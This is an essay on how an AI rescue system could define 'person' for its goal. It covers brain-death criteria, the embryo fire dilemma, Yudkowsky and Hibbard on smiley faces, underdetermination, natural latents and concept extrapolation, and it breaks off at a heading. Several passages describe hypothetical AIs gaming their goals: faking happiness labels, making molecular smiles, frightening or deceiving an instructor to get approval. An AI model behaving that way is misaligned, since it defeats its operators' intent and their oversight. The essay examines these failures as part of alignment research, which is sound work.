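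The guideline no longer matches the legal definition. It replaced "irreversible" with "permanent", meaning that the function has gone and doctors will not try to restore it. It also lets doctors declare death while the brain still regulates some hormones. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*, which is critical of the guideline, treats changes like these as a conflict with the legal definition, and continued hormone regulation is difficult to reconcile with the loss of "all functions". The Uniform Law Commission's *Determination of Death Act* (2023), a draft revision, offered two alternative definitions, one that kept the old wording and one that required permanent coma, no spontaneous breathing and no brainstem reflexes. The commission suspended the project later that year without choosing between them.

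"Permanent" would be a dangerous word to put in a rescue machine's instructions. Someone whose heart stopped a minute ago might recover if a rescuer starts chest compressions, but if nobody is going to start them, the loss of heartbeat is permanent. In a hospital there is usually a reason not to try, such as the patient's refusal or a doctor's judgment that it would be futile. But a machine whose goal covered only the living could exclude casualties from that goal by not trying to revive them.

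| Case | Human organism | Alive | Person, by Warren's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman unconscious from smoke | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she can recover |
| Newborn baby | Yes | Yes | Warren thought not |
| Head whose body is crushed | Disputed | For a few minutes | Yes, while conscious |
| Body whose head is crushed, on a ventilator | Disputed | Not in US law | No |
| Frozen head | Disputed | No, or suspended | Only if someone can revive it |
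| Schiavo, 1990–2005 | Yes | Yes | No, if the diagnosis was right |
| Chimpanzee | No | Yes | In part |

None of these columns works as a list of whom to rescue. The first excludes the chimpanzee, the middle one includes every dog and houseplant in the building, and the last excludes the newborn.

### One child and a tray of embryos

The best-known test case for these disagreements is also about a fire. *Saving Seven Embryos or Saving One Child?* (Damschen and Schönecker, 2006) traces it to a 1989 article by George Annas about a Tennessee court case over seven frozen embryos. Annas, who credited the idea to Leonard Glantz, imagined a laboratory fire with the embryos in one corner, a two-month-old child in another and time to save only the embryos or the child. He doubted that anyone would hesitate to take the child. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, later changed the example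 to ten embryos and a five-year-old girl. He was a member of the President's Council on Bioethics, where the example served as an argument against a ban on using embryos in stem-cell research.

Damschen and Schönecker set out Sandel's argument in three steps:

1. If an embryo is a full person, the rescuer must save ten embryos rather than one child.
2. The rescuer does not have to save the embryos.
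3. So an embryo is not a full person.

The argument is valid, and Damschen and Schönecker accept that ethics has to rely on intuitions like the one in its second step. They reply with other fire cases. In one, the last man on Earth can save either a boy or 100 embryos that artificial wombs could bring to term. In another, the rescuer is the father of two embryos due for transfer to his wife's womb the next day. In a third, the choice is between the embryos and an unconscious woman with a day to live. Many people would save the embryos in at least one of these cases, and nobody would conclude that the boy or the dying woman was not a person. This counts against the first step more than the second, because it shows that someone can be a person without being rescued first.

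Robert George, who sat on the same council, and Christopher Tollefsen made a similar reply in Public Discourse in 2017, after a version with 1,000 embryos spread on Twitter. They believe that embryos are human beings with full moral worth, but they would still let the rescuer take the girl, because she would suffer terror and pain in the fire and her family would grieve more for her than for the embryos. They ask the reader to imagine three comatose patients in place of the embryos. Many people would save the girl then too, without thinking that the patients had lost their moral standing or that a surgeon could kill them for their organs.

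The philosopher Kate Greasley answered by removing the differences from the example. In her version, as Hershenov describes it, the child is a baby already unconscious from smoke, so it will feel nothing. The baby is an orphan whom nobody will miss, and the rescuer has no tie to it or to the embryos. Greasley thinks the rescuer should still obviously save the baby over five embryos, and that a difference in moral status best explains why.

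Hershenov objects that the baby and the embryos still differ greatly in their chances of survival. The baby will live once it is out of the smoke. The embryos may not survive thawing, and those that do will die unless women volunteer to carry them. Army surgeons likewise treat a soldier they can save before one they probably cannot, without ranking the two men's worth. To remove this difference, Hershenov imagines that the baby is also frozen, has only an embryo's chance of surviving the thaw, and has failing kidneys that require a volunteer to stay connected to it for nine months. He finds it much less obvious that this baby should be rescued first.

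That may be so, but the case is now so strange that few people will have a firm intuition about it. A weak intuition is poor evidence that the baby and the embryo are equals. His point about prospects is better, and it doesn't depend on the frozen baby example.

*Why the embryo rescue case is a bad argument against embryonic personhood* argues that the intuition is not evidence about whether embryos count. People readily see a mind in anything that appears to move itself towards a goal, even a triangle on a screen, and an embryo never appears to. People would therefore feel that embryos do not count whether or not they do. This explanation fits Greasley's version less well, since an unconscious baby does not move either, although people may still see a mind in it because they know what babies are usually like. The argument may also apply too widely. People would feel the same about a tray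 of unfertilised eggs, and hardly anyone takes that as a reason to suspend judgment about whether eggs count.

The replies do show that the rescue choice is weak evidence about moral status. Anyone specifying a rescue machine's goal would need more than a complete and correct list of persons, because the order of rescue also depends on pain, prospects and numbers. Sandel and George disagree completely about what an embryo is, yet either could send the machine for the girl, so people can agree on whom to rescue without agreeing on who is a person.

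### The argument of "Unnatural Categories"

Yudkowsky returned to Schiavo in his essay *Unnatural Categories* (24 August 2008). He says people call a poison dangerous if it destroys a kidney, but fatal if it destroys most of the brain, even when a hospital keeps the body breathing. Both poisons destroy an organ, and he argues that people distinguish between them largely because they care much more about brains than about kidneys. He calls a category unnatural when its boundary depends sensitively on what someone values, and he thinks "person" is such a category.

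Applied to rescue, the argument has two premises. The first is that what people value determines the boundary of "person" in hard cases. The second is that ordinary cases do not reveal those values, because every plausible boundary classifies those cases the same way. The conclusion is that a system without those values cannot place the boundary, however good its sensors are.

The poisons do not support the first premise as well as they might. Even a system that cared about nobody would find the difference between a lost kidney and a lost brain extremely useful, because it predicts whether the patient will ever talk, walk or recognise her husband again. Part of the boundary therefore comes from facts about the world. But prediction cannot determine the exact point at which a damaged brain stops being enough, and this is where Schiavo's family disagreed. Some of their dispute was factual,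 since her parents believed that she responded to them. But even people who agreed about every cell in her brain could have disagreed about whether she was gone.

George and Tollefsen would reject the first premise, because they regard it as a biological fact that the boundary lies at conception. Biology supports their view of when a human organism begins, but they also rely on the principle that all living human beings have equal dignity, which is a moral commitment, not a biological finding. Someone who believes in objective moral truths might say that the boundary depends on those truths rather than on anyone's values. The machine would still be in the same position, because scanners can't detect moral truths.

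The second premise is true of ordinary rescues. Firefighters who carry out a healthy woman save a human, a living organism and a conscious being all at once, so even a million such rescues would not show which of these they cared about. But people reveal their values in other ways. They write living wills, sign donor cards, and hold funerals for some of the dead and not for others. They also argue at length about the hard cases. Whether a system could learn the boundary from all this is a separate question, but the record certainly contains disagreement. *In vitro fertilization and the ethics of frozen embryos* (Kamerlin, 2024) reports that the Alabama Supreme Court ruled on 16 February 2024 that embryos in a fertility clinic count as children. Most other courts have not ruled this way. A system that knew all of this would still need to be told whose view to act on.

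The conclusion also depends on an ambiguity in "without the values", which could mean without knowing the values or without sharing them. In a comment on the essay summary posted by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Unnatural Categories*, a reader called torekp correctly noted that one can construct an agent's categories without sharing its values. An anthropologist can learn which animals a village holds sacred without worshipping any of them. A rescue system therefore needs information about what people value but does not have to value the same things, though information alone would not make it act on those values.

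### Rare cases, deference and inclusion

In practice, most rescues involve no borderline case. Burning houses seldom contain frozen heads or chimpanzees, and patients who meet the brain criterion for death are in intensive care. This is a good reply to the problem of recognising a person, but borderline cases are more common after the rescue. Smoke starves the brain of oxygen, and a lack of oxygen caused Schiavo's condition. A mother whom the crew pulls out after several minutes without a heartbeat may be easy to recognise and clearly human, yet never regain consciousness. This can happen in an ordinary fire, and whether it counts as saving her depends on the goal criterion.

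A system could also ask its instructor. The Outcome Pump cannot, but a machine with a radio could report that it had found only a head and wait for an answer. This would often be enough, but it fails if there is no time, if the instructor is unconscious too, or if two people have an equal claim to give the answer, as Schiavo's husband and parents both believed they had. Courts settled that case by asking what she would have wanted, without deciding whether she was still a person. The same approach would suit a rescue machine whenever someone has left clear wishes.

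Yudkowsky's essay also contains an objection to deference. Given an instruction such as "ask me, and see if I say yes", the machine must still decide what counts as "ask", "me" and "say yes". A powerful optimiser might get the yes by frightening or deceiving whoever gave the instruction. Fire crews radio their commanders all the time without anyone having to define "commander", so this worry depends on how powerful the machine is.

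The remaining option is to treat every doubtful case as a person. This is sensible when a mistake would mean only a wasted trip, and rescuers already do something like it. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, as Public Discourse recounts, a police crew saved a canister of 1,400 frozen embryos from a New Orleans hospital, and one of them was born sixteen months later as a boy called Noah. After a bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, deputy fire chief Greg Lyle went into the damaged building. ABC7's *Palm Springs fire official unknowingly saved colleague's embryos in deadly blast* (2025) reports that some of the embryos he saved belonged to a colleague. These rescuers could act without a theory of personhood as long as they thought that the embryos might matter, at least to somebody, and that the risk was acceptable.

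Inclusion stops working when saving one candidate means losing another. Suppose the machine can take either a child, who will certainly live, or a tray of *n* embryos. Let *q* be the chance that a rescued embryo is ever born, and *p* the weight the machine gives an embryo, where 1 is the weight of a child. If only expected lives matter, the machine should take the tray when

*n* × *p* × *q* > 1.

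Suppose *q* is 5%, an invented figure. If the machine includes every doubtful case, *p* is 1, and it would leave the child behind to save any tray of more than 20 embryos. It would still save the girl in Sandel's fire, because the ten embryos there amount to only half an expected birth, which supports Hershenov's point about prospects. In the Twitter version, which has 1,000 embryos, the machine would save the tray if *p* were 10% and the child if *p* were 1%.

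A fertility doctor could estimate *q*, but nobody can measure *p*, and careful thinkers give very different answers. George and Tollefsen accept that some large number of embryos would outweigh the girl, provided that most of them would be carried to birth. Annas and Sandel, on Damschen and Schönecker's reading, would save the girl no matter how many embryos there were. Sandel still thinks embryos deserve respect. In *Debating the Moral Status of the Embryo* (Harvard Magazine, 2004), he compares this to respect for an old-growth forest, which people may still harvest for a weighty enough purpose.

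The same conflict arises in hospitals. If doctors treated everyone with a beating heart as a patient to keep alive, they could not take organs from donors whose brains had died, and some people waiting for those organs would die. Hershenov describes a harsher version of the fertility clinic fire. The embryos are safe in a fireproof freezer, a baby is lying on the floor, and the only way to put out the flames is to open the freezer and throw the liquid that preserves the embryos onto the fire. He does not find it obvious that this is permissible, though many people would do it at once. A machine instructed to protect every possible person would have no way to choose, and the baby would die while it waited.

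## Learning the category from examples instead of defining it

Children can learn to recognise people without a definition, and so can machines. Engineers can show a machine thousands of pictures, mark the ones that contain people, and let it find what those have in common. The result is a learned concept, a category held in the system's internal representations rather than in a written rule, but it is hard to know which category the examples convey.

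### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted machines to learn their goals from examples. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) began by rejecting Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. He thought any such laws would be ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes." Each new exception that the Outcome Pump's user adds has the same problem.

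Hibbard proposed giving machines emotions instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had been doing and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard saw a danger in reducing everyone's happiness to a single number, because the deaths of unhappy people might raise the average that a machine was maximising. He therefore took as his model a mother who values each of her children.

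The plan turns a recognition test into a goal, since the powerful machines will work to produce whatever the simple ones count as a happy human being. In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky used the plan as an example of technical failure. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes his definition of the term: the code faithfully does what the programmer wrote, but not what the programmer thinks it does. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling human faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class. If it did, a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

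Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called these assumptions contradictory. He argued that an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy would also be able to tell a smiley face from a human face, since even simple neural networks can learn the difference.

In *Re*, an email to several discussion lists, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that more intelligence would not help, because the error looks stupid only to someone who already knows which outcome the programmers wanted. He added that while the AI is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so none appear in training for anyone to mark as wrong. Once it can make them, an enormous number of tiny smiles will outweigh its makers' frowns.

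Hibbard (2006) replied nine days later, in *Re*, that people constantly rely on one another to classify things alike, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if its training rewarded agreement with them. It could not match everybody, because people disagree about some cases, but he thought they were almost unanimous about what is human. He had written that the machine should "recognize" humans as accurately as any person does, but he accepted Yudkowsky's correction that "classify in the same way humans do" was better, since accuracy suggests that the right answer is already in the data.

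Hibbard was right that people would agree about the smiley face, but his reply doesn't address the problem of timing. Their agreement helps the machine only if somebody asks them, and nobody thinks to ask about an object that doesn't exist yet.

By then he had revised the plan. In a 2004 version, the machine would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, guided by agreement from "the currently recognized set of humans". This allows for changes in what people are like, but it makes the category circular, because the beings already classed as human decide which others are included. If the starting set left out people who cannot speak, they would have no way to object. If it included something that was not human but could say yes, such as the tiny molecular loudspeakers Yudkowsky imagined chirping "Yes! Good job!", that thing's agreement would count too.

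Hibbard wrote in the same exchange that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 article. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) predicts that the original design would produce cheap animatronic figures acting happy, and notes that Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

### The tank classifier

In *Magical Categories*, an August 2008 post, Yudkowsky returned to the argument and illustrated it with a story about the US Army. Researchers want a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many connections, to detect camouflaged tanks. They take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, then train the network on half of each set. It learns to classify those photographs correctly and does just as well on the other half, which it has never seen. But the Pentagon tries the network on its own photographs and finds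 that it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

Holding back half the photographs guards against a network that memorises its examples, but it could not reveal this mistake because the held-back photographs came from the same days as the others. In both halves, the photographs with tanks were exactly the ones taken on cloudy days. Yudkowsky pointed out in the 2006 emails that the error could just as well go the other way. If the army had wanted a weather detector, it could have supplied the same photographs with the same labels and got a tank detector instead.

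The story is probably not true. Yudkowsky said he had never found an original source and that it might or might not be true. Gwern, a reader who collected the known versions, argued in the comments under Yudkowsky's post that it looks like an urban legend. Citations never lead to anything more specific, and the details keep changing. In one version, for example, the difference lies in how the film was exposed. Ed Fredkin, a computer scientist, came closest to a first-hand account. But he was looking back some fifty years, and he recalled only suggesting that a network might have picked up on the lighting, which does not show that it had.

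There is better evidence for a similar failure in music. In a 2011 recording, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a friend in Italy who had trained a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, on pages of sheet music. It learned to distinguish chorales by Bach from chorales by students at the local conservatory. Minsky noticed that in one bottom corner of the pages, one group had single whole notes, while the other usually had four quarter notes. He guessed that the perceptron was using this difference, and his friend checked and confirmed it.

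Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the tank story being true. It requires only that two categories could coincide on every picture used for training and testing. The story isn't good evidence of how often this happens, because people repeat it for its neatness.

### Many categories fit the same pictures

The general problem is underdetermination: a finite set of examples fits many categories, which disagree about new cases. As an argument about learning from examples, it goes like this:

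1. Any finite set of labelled examples fits many different categories.
2. Those categories disagree about cases unlike the examples.
3. Which category a system learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some categories to others.
4. Nothing guarantees that this bias matches what the people who labelled the examples had in mind.
5. So a system can classify every example correctly and still be wrong about new kinds of case.

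Yudkowsky supports the opening premise by counting possible categories. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible pictures. A category can include or leave out each picture, so there are 2 to the power of 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible categories. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* also gives a smaller example, in which days are sorted by weather into 24 kinds. That allows 2<sup>24</sup>, or 16,777,216, possible categories of day, many of which are only lists of which kinds are in and which are out.

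The same count works for people. Suppose a machine records three things about each object it sees: whether it is upright, whether it is warm, and whether its whole body is in view. That makes eight kinds of object and 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, possible categories. In the training pictures, every person has all three features, and everything else is rubble, which has none of them. The pictures show how to classify two of the eight kinds and leave the other six open, so 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, categories fit them perfectly.

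An unconscious woman on the floor is warm and whole but not upright. Of the 64 categories that fit the training pictures, 32 include her and 32 leave her out. A machine that treats all 64 as equally likely has learned nothing about whether she is a person, and ten thousand more pictures of people standing up would not change that. If the machine also recorded a fourth feature, and the training pictures again showed only one kind of person and one kind of rubble, 16,384 categories would fit.

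Yudkowsky applied the argument to Terri Schiavo. He wrote that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not enable an AI to decide whether switching off her life support was murder. The Greeks had no life support, so nobody labelling those pictures would have had reason to think about the questions her case raised. The example is dated, because the internet text used to train today's systems discusses Schiavo at length, including what the courts and her family said. The point now applies to cases that have not happened yet, such as a revived frozen head.

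### Noticing that a case is unusual

When Hibbard said that a superintelligence would not be "fooled" by smiley faces, he conflated discrimination with classification. Discrimination is telling that two things differ, which a computer can do for any two photographs by comparing their pixels. Classification is deciding which of them belongs in the category. Comparing pixels does not settle that because, as Yudkowsky put it, a picture of 65,536 pixels has no 65,537th pixel that marks it as a positive example.

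In a comment under his post, he gave an example that is closer to the fire case than smiley faces are. The smile of someone who has had half their face burned off looks very different from the smiles in a training set, and so does a molecular smiley face. A capable system would notice that both were unusual, but it would not learn from this that people count the burned person's smile as a smile and reject the molecular one.

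A rescue machine has the same difficulty with a woman covered in soot and a mannequin in a firefighter's coat, since neither looks much like the people in ordinary photographs. It would leave the woman behind if it rejected whatever was unusual, but accepting whatever was unusual would lead it to carry out furniture as well.

### What learners prefer

The 64 categories are equally likely only for a learner with no preferences, and such a learner would be useless. Real learners tend to settle on simple, general categories and ignore irrelevant detail. One way to express this mathematically is to weight each category by 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, where *k* is the length in bits of its shortest description. An arbitrary exception that takes ten more bits to state, such as "but not if her left foot is hidden", then makes a category 1,024 times less likely. Nearly all the categories in Yudkowsky's count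 consist of such exceptions, so their number matters very little.

In the post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky mocked the idea of getting a computer to play chess by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves, which he called a belief of the 1950s. A reader commenting 16 years later, in about 2024, said the approach had since worked, citing ChessGPT, a language model that plays chess, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which now judges positions with a neural network. That reader thought the post's main point still stood. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who comments as TurnTrout, replied that it did not. He considered the counting arguments wrong, or at least irrelevant, because Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about inductive biases. He also put the smiley-face question to a language model and reported that it answered correctly.

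Turner is right that the count is a poor guide to a learner with strong preferences. Yudkowsky wrote in the same post that learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias", so the two disagree only about whether the biases of real systems suit human purposes. Chess is weak evidence about that because its rules determine who has won and stay the same in new games, whereas the worry about "person" concerns cases unlike any in the training data.

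The language model's answer bears more directly on the question, although people had been discussing molecular smiley faces online since 2006 and the model may have been trained on some of that discussion. Another reader objected that a model trained to give answers that people rate highly would get this one right regardless of its other properties. But to do so it must be able to identify where people draw the line, which is what Hibbard said a machine could learn. This ability doesn't show that the model has that line as a goal. Yudkowsky adds in his own post that even a perfect concept of a human smile would make a terrible goal, since a powerful enough machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

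A preference for simplicity also leaves some ambiguity. In the example with eight kinds of object, the simplest categories that fit the training pictures use one feature each: everything upright, everything warm, or everything whole. This narrows the choice from 64 categories to three, but the three disagree about every kind of object that the pictures left open.

| Found in the building | If people are whatever is upright | If people are whatever is warm | If people are whatever is whole |
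|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious woman on the floor | Left out | Included | Included |
| Man standing half hidden by a door | Included | Included | Left out |
| Man under a fallen ceiling, one hand showing | Left out | Included | Left out |
| Shop-window dummy | Included | Left out | Included |
| Dressmaker's form with no head | Included | Left out | Left out |
| Cold body on the floor | Left out | Left out | Included |

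A crew looking for survivors would agree with "warm" in all six rows, but would disagree about a dog, which is also warm. But nothing in the training pictures favours "warm" over the other two categories, and all three are equally simple.

Sometimes the simplest category that fits the examples is the wrong one. In the tank story, the brightness of the sky is much simpler to describe than a tank, so a learner biased toward simple categories would be more likely to learn to detect the weather. Soares has a similar worry about training on examples of happy people and suffering people. The simplest generalisation might be that human-shaped things that proclaim their happiness are of great value, and animatronic figures would fit that description.

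### Natural abstractions

The case for learned concepts is stronger if learning starts before anyone supplies labels. In 2008 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested in the comments that the ability to form reliable deep abstractions might be the key to intelligence. A system that has watched people for a long time without labels should form a concept of them, because that concept helps to predict much of what happens. The labels then only have to pick out one of the concepts it already has. If it has a million, about twenty yes-or-no examples could be enough, because 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million, but the examples have to be well chosen. Twenty pictures of people standing up would hardly narrow the choice.

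AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason to expect that the machine's concepts will resemble ours. A natural abstraction is a summary of the world that many different learners would arrive at because it carries the information useful at a distance. For example, somebody across the street from a fire cannot follow every molecule of a woman at a window, but knowing that she is there, alive and waving is enough to predict most of what she will do that could matter to them. According to the hypothesis, the world allows many such summaries, and people and machines will tend to find the same ones.

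Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have made part of this precise with what they call natural latents. A latent variable is something that an observer infers instead of observing it directly. Let *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>*n*</sub> be the observable parts of some situation. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. One is that the parts are independent given Λ, so that once an observer knows Λ, no part reveals anything more about the others:

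P(*X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>*n*</sub> | Λ) = P(*X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ) × … × P(*X*<sub>*n*</sub> | Λ).

The other condition is redundancy. An observer who is missing any one of the parts can still work out Λ from the rest:

Λ = *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(all the parts except *X*<sub>*i*</sub>), for every *i*.

Take a face, a voice and body heat as the parts, and let Λ be whether there is a person in the room. Suppose that half of all rooms are occupied, and that each sign turns up in 90% of occupied rooms and 10% of empty ones, with independent errors. These figures are invented. A crew that doesn't know whether a room is occupied will find that the signs go together. Heat turns up in 50% of all rooms but in 82% of those with a voice, because

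0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Once the crew knows that somebody is inside, the chance of heat is 90% whether or not anyone has heard a voice. The signs are connected only through the person's presence, so the independence condition holds.

To test redundancy, suppose the person is lying face down, so the crew can't use the face as a sign. If the crew finds both a voice and heat, the odds that somebody is there are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or about 99%. In 18% of rooms it finds only one of the two, which leaves the odds even, so with only three signs the redundancy condition holds roughly at best. Real people give off many more signs, such as footsteps, breath, shadows and the sound of a door, so losing any one makes less difference.

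As in the earlier calculation, a dog in the room breaks the independence condition. A learner that noticed this would find that a variable covering both people and dogs works better than "is there a person here?"

The formal conditions are useful because they explain when two observers must share a concept. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Natural Latents* (2025), prove a result of this kind. Suppose that a machine and a fire crew have the same expectations about faces, voices and heat but summarise them with different variables. The machine's variable, *M*, meets the independence condition, and the crew's variable, *C*, meets the redundancy condition. The exact version of the proof is short:

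1. Fix the value of *M*. The face, the voice and the heat now vary independently of one another.
2. The crew can work out *C* without the face, so a change in the face alone cannot change *C*.
3. The same holds for the voice and for the heat.
4. Nothing else could change *C*, so fixing *M* fixes *C* as well.

The machine's variable therefore contains everything in the crew's. If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other, so the crew and the machine have the same concept even if the machine represents it very differently. In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and the paper extends the result to allow for small errors.

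Wentworth and Lorell state an important assumption of the theorem, that the two observers already make the same predictions about the same observable things. A crew that sees faces and a machine that sees only infrared do not meet this assumption. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee that one observer's variable can be translated into the other's. If a concept fails the conditions, the theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the machine has it. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained systems represent people in a form like ours.

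Yudkowsky raised another difficulty in his reply to Legg. He agreed that deep abstractions matter but denied that any single one is the right way to classify a thing. An apple is a red object, a product of evolution and an economic resource, and a person can similarly be classified as an animal, a speaker or a tenant. In a healthy adult, the signs of a living body and the signs of a mind occur together, so one variable seems to cover both. In Schiavo they no longer did, and a good learner would use one variable for the body and another for the mind. Both variables could be natural, and the mathematics would not determine which one a rescuer should care about.

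Legg went further and argued that human morality is itself a natural category for any machine that lives among people, because nobody can predict what people do without understanding their values. Yudkowsky replied with the example of Bob, who believes that a locked safe contains a diamond but has no way to look inside. To predict what Bob will do, an observer needs to know what he believes, not whether the diamond exists. Similarly, a machine that predicts people will learn what they call right, or whom they call a person, without working out what they would conclude if they thought longer. This is a fair reply to Legg, though knowing whom people already call a person would be enough for nearly every rescue.

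### Asking about the cases that remain

If several categories still fit, the machine could find cases that they classify differently and ask about them. Soares proposes that a system learning values from examples should identify features that its training data gives no information about and ask its operators about them. For the three simple categories, no number of further pictures of people standing up would settle which is right, so the machine would ask about the woman on the floor. Learning that she is a person would eliminate "upright", and a second question, about the man half hidden by the door, would eliminate "whole".

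The hard part is knowing which questions to ask. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. If everyone in the training data lived at sea level, the data leaves open whether people on mountains count. The system may not see, as a human would, that brains matter more than elevation.

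Soares considers this an open problem and suggests studying how people learn concepts from very few examples. He also suggests giving the system a model of its operators, since a good enough model would already imply that they care more about brains than about breezes. The difficulty then is to design a system that uses this knowledge correctly.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has worked on what should happen when the features behind a category stop occurring together. He calls the breakdown "model splintering" and the repair "concept extrapolation". In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he explains the problem to Filan with pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, every other face has the word "sad", and an AI gets its reward according to the labels. The AI then becomes able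 to change the writing, so it can produce a miserable face marked "happy". Armstrong wants the system to recognise then that its reward could have referred to either the expression or the word, and to generate both as candidates.

He has a partial answer to the question about wind and brains. In another experiment, each picture shows one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one. For a computer there are hundreds, because any curve in either zero is enough to tell the pictures apart. Pictures without labels show which of these features are worth separating. If the system later sees many pictures of a zero above a one, it should consider the upper and lower digits separately, because they no longer always match. It does not need to separate the left and right halves of a zero as long as they always appear together.

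This would spare the operators many questions, but not the one about wind. Wind varies independently of people, and the operators could know which features vary independently without knowing which ones matter.

A machine may stop using the terms in which a category was defined. Soares describes a system that is supposed to make diamond, which its programmers define as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The system then adopts a better theory of physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons rather than atoms. Unless it can work out that the programmers meant a nucleus with six protons when they wrote "carbon", it may find no diamond and have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. A category of person defined by heat patches and outlines could fail in the same way once a machine began to represent people differently.

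Armstrong says an old concept sometimes has one obvious successor and sometimes several. A car painted a new colour is still a car, but the everyday idea of temperature has at least two successors, the quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. "Person" is probably like temperature, with "living human body" and "conscious mind" as plausible successors.

He offers a more encouraging precedent in the American declaration that all men are created equal, which he says led fairly directly to votes for women, though its writers did not intend this. It is a good example because it extended who counts. But that took over a century of argument, and those who now call it a success judge it by values that the argument itself helped to spread. A machine that had to extrapolate in advance could not check its answer that way.

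Armstrong knows of no theory that says concept extrapolation must work or must fail, and he regards the question as more experimental than theoretical. With his mathematical version, it is easy to construct toy cases where it succeeds, and others where there are too many options and mistakes do too much harm. He also concedes that a system trained on videos of happy people can always explain its data perfectly by supposing that the videos themselves are what matters. He strongly believes, but has not proved, that designers could rule this out fairly easily and that the next best explanation would be actual happy people. It is at least much easier to fit the videos to people than to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter.

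A fire leaves little time for questions, so a rescue machine would have to ask during training most of its questions about what counts as a person. Unlike many other systems, it can sometimes act before it has an answer. If its candidate categories classify a shape under a blanket differently, and nobody else is waiting to be rescued, it can carry the shape outside and ask about it there.

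## How trained systems recognise people, and where they fail

Engineers have trained computers on a large scale to find people in pictures, mainly so that cars can avoid hitting them. When such a system fails to protect someone, the category "person" may have been hard to learn, or the system may have learned it but been used in conditions unlike those in its training pictures. The system may also have recognised people well enough, but the design around it failed. The right repair depends on which explanation the evidence supports.

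### Boxes, scores and thresholds

A person detector is a neural network that takes a picture and returns boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. To train one, people draw boxes around everyone in thousands of pictures. The network then produces its own boxes for the same pictures, and a training program adjusts the network's connections to bring those boxes closer to the hand-drawn ones.

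Researchers then score the detector on pictures it has not seen. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, use the standard rule, which compares each of the detector's boxes with the nearest hand-drawn one:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them.

A detector's box counts as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box, meaning the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. Suppose the hand-drawn box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall. If the detector draws a box of the same size 25 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 15,000/25,000, or 0.6, and the box is correct. If it is 50 pixels too far, the overlap is only 0.33, which counts as both a missed person and a false alarm.

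This overlap rule suits cars, which must locate pedestrians exactly, but it is too strict for rescue. A detector might draw a box 20 pixels square around the hand of a man under a fallen ceiling. If the box drawn by a human annotator covered his whole body, the overlap would be 0.02 and the detection would count as a miss, even though it would help a fire crew find him.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the people in the picture that it finds. If there are ten people in a picture and the detector draws twelve boxes, eight of them correct, its precision is 8/12, or 67%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. Studies of pedestrian detection usually report the miss rate, which is the share of people the detector misses, in this case 20%.

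An engineer also has to choose a threshold, the confidence score below which the system ignores a box. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that a detector called Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2% of pedestrians when they kept every box and 10.8% when they kept only boxes with a score of at least 0.75. For another detector, ALFNet, the miss rate rose from 7.2% to 60.6%. A lower threshold finds more people but causes more false alarms. A rescue machine should usually have a lower threshold than a car, because a fire crew should often search a room even if it is probably empty, whereas a car that brakes hard for nothing may cause an accident.

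A vision-language model takes a picture and a question in ordinary language, and answers in words. Its makers train it largely on pictures paired with text, so it learns about people from captions and stories as well as from outlines. It has no fixed list of labels, so a rescuer could ask it whether the lump in the bed might be a child. But its answer may not include a box or a confidence score, which makes it harder to locate the person exactly or to choose how cautious the system should be.

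### Children, skin tone and posture

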